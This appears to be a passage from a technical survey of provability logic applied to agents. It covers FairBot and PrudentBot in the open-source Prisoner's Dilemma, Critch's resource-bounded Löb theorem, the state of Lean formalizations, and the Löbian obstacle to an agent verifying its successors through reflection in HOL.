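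The construction reuses the arithmetization from the second theorem and needs no new coding of syntax. T must have a formula for the recursive function h and satisfy D1, D2 and provable Σ1-completeness, the last of which is used in fact 3 for a statement about h. The basic diagonal lemma is not enough, because the definition of h refers to proofs about h itself. Saitou and Noguchi proved two extensions of the lemma. One produces several sentences that refer to one another's codes, and the other produces a formula with free variables that refers to its own code.

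### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

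Earlier authors had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against an equivalent program written slightly differently. Another idea is to simulate the opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. To prove theorems about such agents, Barasz and colleagues treat them as formulas of PA with one free variable. An agent X cooperates with Y if the sentence X(⌜Y⌝) is true.

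When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the definition. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be the reverse. By definition, PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. The argument, first given by Vladimir Slepnev, is as follows:

1. PA ⊢ □A ∧ □B → A ∧ B (the definitions)
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B (D1 and D2)
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B (lines 1 and 2)
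4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B (Löb's theorem)

PA therefore proves B, so both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate. Line 2 is a law of GL that depends on D1 and D2, although Barasz and colleagues label it a tautology.

Finite models show why both agents cooperate. At a world with no accessible worlds, □A and □B are automatically true, so both agents cooperate. □A and □B are then also true at any world that can access only such worlds, and by induction both agents cooperate at every world. The result depends on FairBot needing a proof to cooperate. If two agents instead defect exactly when they can prove that the other defects, the same argument shows that both defect.

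The two FairBots can use different codings of formulas, or even different theories, and still cooperate. One can search for proofs in PA plus Con(PA) and the other in PA plus ¬Con(PA), since both theories prove everything PA proves. However, the second FairBot is unsafe because it can cooperate with a defector, which a FairBot that uses a sound theory never does. Suppose the opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, this opponent defects, but PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates, so the second FairBot cooperates.

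*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a relative of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so does my opponent". For two such agents, A ↔ □(A → B) and B ↔ □(B → A). Since □(A ∧ B) implies both right-hand sides, it implies A ∧ B, so Löb's theorem again gives A ∧ B.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although FairBot would do better to defect. Barasz and colleagues count this as a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which one can describe as "cooperating" by not making its host sicker, but which nobody would repay by infecting their friends.

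Their PrudentBot cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus Con(PA) proves that X defects against DefectBot, which defects against everyone.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a defector if PA is sound.

The second condition uses a stronger theory because of the second incompleteness theorem. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is false. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, or Con(PA). PA cannot prove this, but PA plus Con(PA) can. FairBot thus meets the second condition, and PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots. PrudentBot also meets the second condition, for a similar reason. If both conditions used PA, PrudentBot would defect against itself.

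An agent that considers only how its opponent acts toward it cannot do as well. Suppose such an agent X provably cooperates with FairBot. Then PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X, and it also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X cannot distinguish the two, so it cooperates with CooperateBot too.

PrudentBot is not the best agent against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory definition of an optimal agent. They also doubt that their results apply directly to people or organizations, because the setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

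### Computing the outcome without searching for proofs

Barasz and colleagues call X a modal agent if a formula of GL describes its action in terms of what PA proves about its opponent's behaviour towards X and towards certain simpler modal agents. Every mention of the opponent's behaviour must be inside a □. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents. Two of the authors wrote a program that computes what any two modal agents do to each other.

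The method uses a chain of worlds 0, 1, 2, ..., in which each world sees every lower-numbered world. The value of □A at world n depends only on worlds below n, so one can compute the agents' actions in order, starting at world 0. Chains are enough because the final formulas contain no variables, and a proof checked in Lean shows that GL proves such a formula exactly when it is true at every world in the chain. The table gives the first agent's action at each world, where C means "cooperate" and D means "defect".

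| Match | Formula for the first agent's action | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | true | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | true | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |

The values eventually stop changing because, as *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains, an agent's formula combines finitely many formulas of the form □A. On a chain, each of these can change only once, from true to false.

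The final value is the agent's actual move. The early worlds represent cases where PA, or PA plus Con(PA), is inconsistent. At world 0, for example, □⊥ is true, so FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. If PA is sound, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are all false, so only the later worlds represent the real outcome.

### What connects the logic to agents

GL alone establishes the core of the FairBot result. Write ⊡A for A ∧ □A. Then GL proves

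⊡(□q → p) ∧ ⊡(□p → q) → p ∧ q.

This formula contains no reference to arithmetic or programs, and the HOL Light prover is designed to prove or refute formulas of this kind. Applying the formula to agents requires several more steps.

Lean already has the first one, a provability predicate for PA that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. It also has a proof that every theorem of GL holds for provability in PA.

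FairBot also needs a formula F(x) that refers to its own code, with PA ⊢ F(⌜X⌝) ↔ □X(⌜F⌝) for every agent X. The diagonal lemma for formulas with free variables gives such an F when applied to the condition "substituting the code f into the formula with code x gives a provable sentence", with f as F's own code. Lean has the lemma, the substitution function and the provability predicate, so the remaining work should be short.

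For arbitrary modal agents, we must also show that the formulas determine a unique outcome. If p occurs only inside □ in A(p), there is a formula D without p for which GL proves D ↔ A(D), and any two such formulas are equivalent. Saitou and Noguchi mechanized this theorem, but they state uniqueness only for formulas that GL proves to be fixed points. The sentences describing agents are sentences of arithmetic, so Barasz and colleagues need a stronger version in which the two fixed-point equations are hypotheses inside GL. Induction along the worlds of a finite model proves this version without further arithmetization.

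FairBot's safety against defectors depends on the soundness of PA. If "X cooperates" is a Σ1 sentence, as it is when X is a program that eventually outputs its choice, Σ1-soundness is enough, and it has been proved for PA in Lean. For opponents described by more complex formulas, PA must be sound for those formulas too.

The link to actual programs is weaker. FairBot has to defect when no proof exists, but no algorithm can determine this in every case. Barasz and colleagues therefore prove their theorems about formulas, and for agents that could run as programs, they rely on versions that limit proof length.

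PA must also be able to reason about a program's behaviour. If P is a program that searches for proofs, PA has to prove that if PA proves that X cooperates with P, then P cooperates with X. A formula that gives P's correct output on each input might not let PA prove this, for the same reason that Church's thesis did not give Bailitis D2. PA would need a formula for an interpreter and general laws about how it runs. The closest component in the proofs described so far is the machine that Claude defined in BRA for Chaitin's theorem.

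*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* presents what it calls the first Lean 4 formalization of games between programs that search for proofs about each other. It covers nine programs with bounded proof search and includes machine-checked theorems about how they play against one another. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Jan Ondras instead mechanizes a system of binding commitments for AI agents that cannot read each other's code.

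Another approach is to avoid arithmetic. *Löb's Theorem*, by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, proves the theorem in Agda by representing the statements and proofs of a type theory as typed data rather than as numbers. An interpretation in Agda shows that this type theory is consistent if Agda is. The four-line FairBot argument needs only Löb's theorem and the basic laws of □, so it would also work in a type theory that has them, though the result would not be about PA.

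As of October 2026, there appears to be no published machine-checked proof of the original FairBot theorem for PA that starts from an arithmetized provability predicate.

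## Bounded proof search and agents that trust their successors

FairBot's search for a proof may never end, so an agent that runs as a program has to stop searching at some point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that some readers therefore doubted that the cooperation results would apply to finite computations. Andrew Critch, then a MIRI researcher, answered with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He circulated it as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) and published the journal version as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

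### Löb's theorem with a length limit

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the theorem to a program called DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The program checks every string of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them is a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects.

When two copies meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. About 95% of the roughly 100 computer science students and faculty whom Critch and colleagues asked guessed that both would defect. Each copy would have to prove that the other finds a proof about the first, and so on, which seems to imply that both searches run out and both copies defect.

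Write □[k]φ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and lg k for the base-2 logarithm of k, which is about the number of binary digits in k. Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of lg k. The theorem is that if

T ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)),

then there is a number k₂ such that

T ⊢ ∀k > k₂ p(k).

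For DUPOC, p(k) is "two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate" and f(k) = k. The hypothesis holds because each copy cooperates when it finds a proof of at most k characters.

Critch and colleagues' growth condition is too weak because it requires only that f exceed *some* multiple of lg k. If f(k) is smaller than the length of the sentence p(k), no proof of p(k) fits within the limit. T can prove this, so the hypothesis holds for every p, including k ≠ k. This error does not affect their results, which use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2.

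### The derivability conditions with lengths

The proof needs a bounded form of each derivability condition. The "expansion function" e(k) limits the length of T's proof that a given proof of length k exists.

- D1: if φ has a proof of k characters, then □[k]φ has a proof of at most e(k) characters.
- D2: T ⊢ □[a](φ → ψ) → (□[b]φ → □[2a + b + c]ψ), for some constant c. The new proof joins the two old ones and writes out ψ, which is shorter than φ → ψ.
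- D3: T ⊢ □[k]φ → □[e(k)]□[k]φ.
- Instantiation: if T ⊢ ∀k φ(k), then T proves that each φ(k) has a proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of lg k, for k > 1. Such a proof consists of the general proof, which is the same for every k, and a few copies of a short name for k.

Choose a function g that outgrows every multiple of lg k while e(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The argument then follows the earlier proof of Löb's theorem:

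1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula L(k) with T ⊢ L(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]L(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. By instantiation and D2, □[g(k)]L(k) → p(k) has a proof that is only slightly longer. By D3, □[g(k)]L(k) has a proof of at most e(g(k)) characters. Joining them gives a proof of p(k).
3. If k is large, this proof has fewer than f(k) characters, so the hypothesis gives p(k). T has now proved □[g(k)]L(k) → p(k), and therefore L(k), for all large k.
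4. Step 3 is a single proof that covers all large k. By instantiation, each L(k) has a proof whose length is a multiple of lg k, which is less than g(k) once k is large enough. So □[g(k)]L(k) holds, and p(k) follows.

The argument works only if f outgrows e(c · lg k) for every constant c. Critch and colleagues assume that e is linear, which the 2016 version presents as likely but does not prove. For DUPOC(k), any polynomial e would suffice. But if e(k) were 2^k, then e(c · lg k) would be k^c, so f would have to outgrow every power of k, and the theorem would no longer cover DUPOC(k).

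The choice of numerals matters just as much. If the only name for k were S(S(…0)), a sentence about DUPOC(k) would have more than k characters. No proof of it would fit within DUPOC(k)'s limit, so the two copies would defect for every k. Numerals built by doubling, which are also available in PA, avoid this. For example, 13 can be written as ((2 + 1) × 2) × 2 + 1. The unbounded theorem is the same for either kind of numeral.

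### How large the limit has to be

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that k₂ in a draft of Critch's paper might be a "non-standard" number, an element of some models of PA that is larger than every numeral. No real program could search that far. The objection does not apply to the theorem as stated above, because k₂ is chosen in the metatheory and is therefore an ordinary number, though the theorem does not specify its size.

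Trying all strings in alphabetical order also takes exponential time. Critch and colleagues reply that the order makes no difference to the theorem. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs written in HOL or Coq, with heuristic proof search, could cooperate on an ordinary computer. How different the two programs could be is left as an open problem.

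Length limits also make some outcomes harder to determine. CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues conjecture that when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, but they have no proof. The outcome for the unbounded versions can be found using the chain of worlds for modal agents. DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects at world 0, but DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates at every later world, so the actual outcome matches the conjecture. A proof for the bounded versions has to show that one agent's search fails and that the other agent cannot prove this within its own limit.

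*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes a pair of agents whose cooperation has a more direct proof. Let A and B be the sentences "the first agent cooperates" and "the second agent cooperates". The first agent looks for a proof of A → B, and the second for a proof of A.

1. If A holds, the first agent has found a proof, so by D3 there is a proof of A.
2. The second agent therefore cooperates, so T ⊢ A → B.
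3. The first agent finds this proof and cooperates, and then so does the second.

The second agent has to find a proof about the first agent's proof, so if the first agent's limit is a, the second agent's limit must be at least about e(a). The argument avoids Löb's theorem but still depends on D3.

### What Lean has on proof size

The Lean project contains no version of Critch's theorem, but Saitou and Noguchi proved two results about the sizes of proofs, which they measure by the proofs' codes. Let T be Σ1-sound, Δ1-definable and contain IΣ1, let f be a Σ1-definable function, and let e now be any number. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "no proof of G has a code below f(e)". Then:

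- G is true. A proof of G with a code below f(e) would make "G has such a proof" a true Σ1 sentence. T would prove that sentence and hence ¬G, so T would be inconsistent.
- T proves G, because T can compute f(e) and check every number below it.
- Every proof of G in T has a code of at least f(e).

One choice for f is supexp, where supexp(e) is the result of starting with e and applying the function 2^x a total of e times. For example, supexp(2) = 16 and supexp(3) = 2^256.

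A lower bound on a proof's code implies a lower bound on its length only if short proofs have small codes. Saitou and Noguchi estimate that their coding gives an n-character formula or proof a code of about 2^n, so a proof with code N has about log₂ N characters. O'Connor's codes grow much faster, so even a short proof can have an enormous code.

Saitou and Noguchi suggest e = 10⁹ as a value for which nobody could ever write down a proof of G. By their own estimate, e = 4 is enough. Since supexp(4) = 2^(2^65,536), every proof would have about 2^65,536 characters. This conclusion does not depend much on the estimate, because e = 5 would be enough even if the code of an n-character proof were as large as 2^(2^n).

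G has a much shorter proof in T plus Con(T), since T proves Con(T) → G without checking any cases. The second Lean result, due to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, shows that every new axiom shortens some proofs dramatically. If T does not prove σ, then for every computable function f there is a theorem π of T such that

f(code of the smallest proof of π in T + σ) < code of the smallest proof of π in T.

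To see why, suppose this failed for some f. For any sentence φ, T + σ has an easy proof of σ ∨ φ, so one could compute an upper bound on the smallest proof of σ ∨ φ in T, if T proves it. Checking all codes up to that bound would determine whether T proves σ ∨ φ, or equivalently whether T + ¬σ proves φ. But T + ¬σ is a consistent theory containing IΣ1, so no algorithm decides what it proves.

### What a bounded theorem in Lean would still need

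The existing proof of D3 would be a poor starting point for Critch's theorem, because its numerals are sums of ones. A k-character proof has a code of about 2^k, so writing that code as a sum of ones takes about 2^k characters, and e would grow at least exponentially. The theorem would still hold for agents with enormous search limits, but not for DUPOC(k).

Short numerals would not be enough by themselves, because the usual proof of D3 handles a bounded statement such as ∀i < j α(i) by combining a separate proof for each i. If j has n binary digits, there may be nearly 2^n such proofs.

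The same difficulty arises in Buss's theory S¹₂, which can define every polynomial-time function but does not prove that 2^x exists for every x. S¹₂ may therefore be unable to prove that the combined proof exists, so the usual argument for D3 may not work there.

To prove D3, it is enough to prove σ → □σ for Σ₁ᵇ formulas, a smaller class than Σ1, because checking a proof takes only polynomially many steps in the proof's length. Proving D3 this way would also keep e polynomial, as DUPOC requires.

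### The Löbian obstacle

Besides using proofs to predict other agents, an agent might want to build a successor, perhaps an improved version of itself, and prove beforehand that the successor will act safely. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates further agents like itself, and calls the difficulty of trusting these successors the Löbian obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013.

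Suppose an agent performs an action b only if it has a proof in T of Safe(b), and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot list the successor's actions in advance, especially if the successor is better at finding proofs. It can reason only that the successor will do b if T proves Safe(b). To conclude that b will be safe, it needs

T ⊢ □Safe(b) → Safe(b)

for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(b) for every b, including actions that are not safe. If the successor may act on any kind of theorem, the agent needs □φ → φ for every φ, and the case φ = ⊥ makes T inconsistent.

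An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, since a strong theory can prove that a weaker theory's theorems are true. But that successor can trust only agents with even weaker theories, so the theory gets weaker with each generation.

Limiting the length of proofs helps a little, because a consistent T proves □[k]φ → φ for any particular k and φ. If some string of up to k characters is a proof of φ, T proves φ. Otherwise, T proves ¬□[k]φ by an exhaustive check of those strings. But this check makes the length of the proof exponential in k, so an agent relying on this method could trust only successors with far smaller limits than its own.

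### Reflection in HOL

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) mechanized part of a possible solution in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. Both systems use higher-order logic (HOL). They work with two copies of this logic, proving theorems in "outer HOL" about "inner HOL".

Given a proposition φ, their program produces a separate theorem of outer HOL stating that if inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ. This works even when φ is false, in which case the theorem implies that inner HOL does not prove ⌜φ⌝.

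These theorems assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many of them. Such a cardinal provides a model of set theory, and hence of inner HOL. The case φ = ⊥ states that inner HOL is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, outer HOL cannot prove this without some such assumption.

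Ramana Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model. But a model could give φ a different meaning, for example by interpreting the symbol for "safe" as some other property. The program therefore builds a model in which each symbol has the same meaning as in outer HOL. It starts with the smallest parts of φ and proves at each stage that the inner expression denotes a copy of what the outer one denotes. This part has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

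Formulas of inner HOL are trees, and proofs about them can use the full strength of outer HOL, so the work requires no arithmetization in the sense of the earlier proofs. It does not need D2 or D3 either, because inner HOL does not have to prove anything about its own proofs.

### A level for each update

A reflection theorem of this kind works only once, because proofs in inner HOL cannot use the assumption about the cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method with a technique called model polymorphism. Consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Version v₀ installs v only if it has a proof in HOL of

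∀t (C(t) → Safe(t, v)).

For any suitable definition of Safe, their program proves that if inner HOL proves this sentence, then

∀t (C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)).

Reflection thus costs one cardinal. But installing v also uses up one update:

1. Suppose someone has verified Safe(0, v₀), the part of v₀'s behaviour that does not involve replacement.
2. To prove Safe(t + 1, v₀), one has to show Safe(t, v) for every v that v₀ might install.
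3. Given C(t + 1), the reflection theorem shows exactly this.
4. Hence ∀t (C(t) → Safe(t, v₀)).

The last line has the same form as the sentence that v₀ requires of v. The new version and its successors can therefore use the same replacement rule, with no loss of strength between generations.

However, v₀ is safe for every number of updates only if C(t) holds for every t, which HOL does not prove. Standard set theory can build a model in which this holds if we also assume that a still larger cardinal, called a Mahlo cardinal, exists. Set theorists often study such assumptions, but they are strong assumptions to rely on for the safety of a file.

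An earlier technique, parametric polymorphism, uses an unknown number κ in a similar role. One worry was that some agent in the chain would eventually discover that κ was too small. But according to the discussion under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such agents never discover anything about κ.

### How far this is from an agent

In Fallenstein and Kumar's development, Safe is a placeholder for any suitable property, and their concrete example is just v ≠ t + 1. They did not build the operating system, and nothing in the development chooses actions or pursues a goal. They planned to apply the method to a self-modifying system, but no such application appears to have followed.

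Fallenstein and Kumar compare their approach with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only sentences that the old rules could already prove. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the old checker doesn't have to show that provable sentences are true. A replacement can make proofs shorter or faster to check, but it can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest requiring instead that every sentence the new checker accepts be true, which would allow stronger checkers.

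Later work addresses separate parts of the problem. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach extend the formalization of HOL inside HOL to definitions that give one symbol different meanings at different types. They study the consistency of the logic, not agents. *Understanding Trust* argues that one usually has to study a whole agent design, because a desirable property rarely carries over to successors by itself.

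A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, questions how much the obstacle matters. It suggests that an AI system could become very capable while part of its learning algorithm stayed fixed, which might make it easier to argue that the system keeps its desirable properties. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that keeps even more fixed. It changes only a small adapter and the software around a frozen model, and accepts a change if a statistical test keeps the risk of error within a set limit. This requires no proof that the system's own reasoning is sound, but the test can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.
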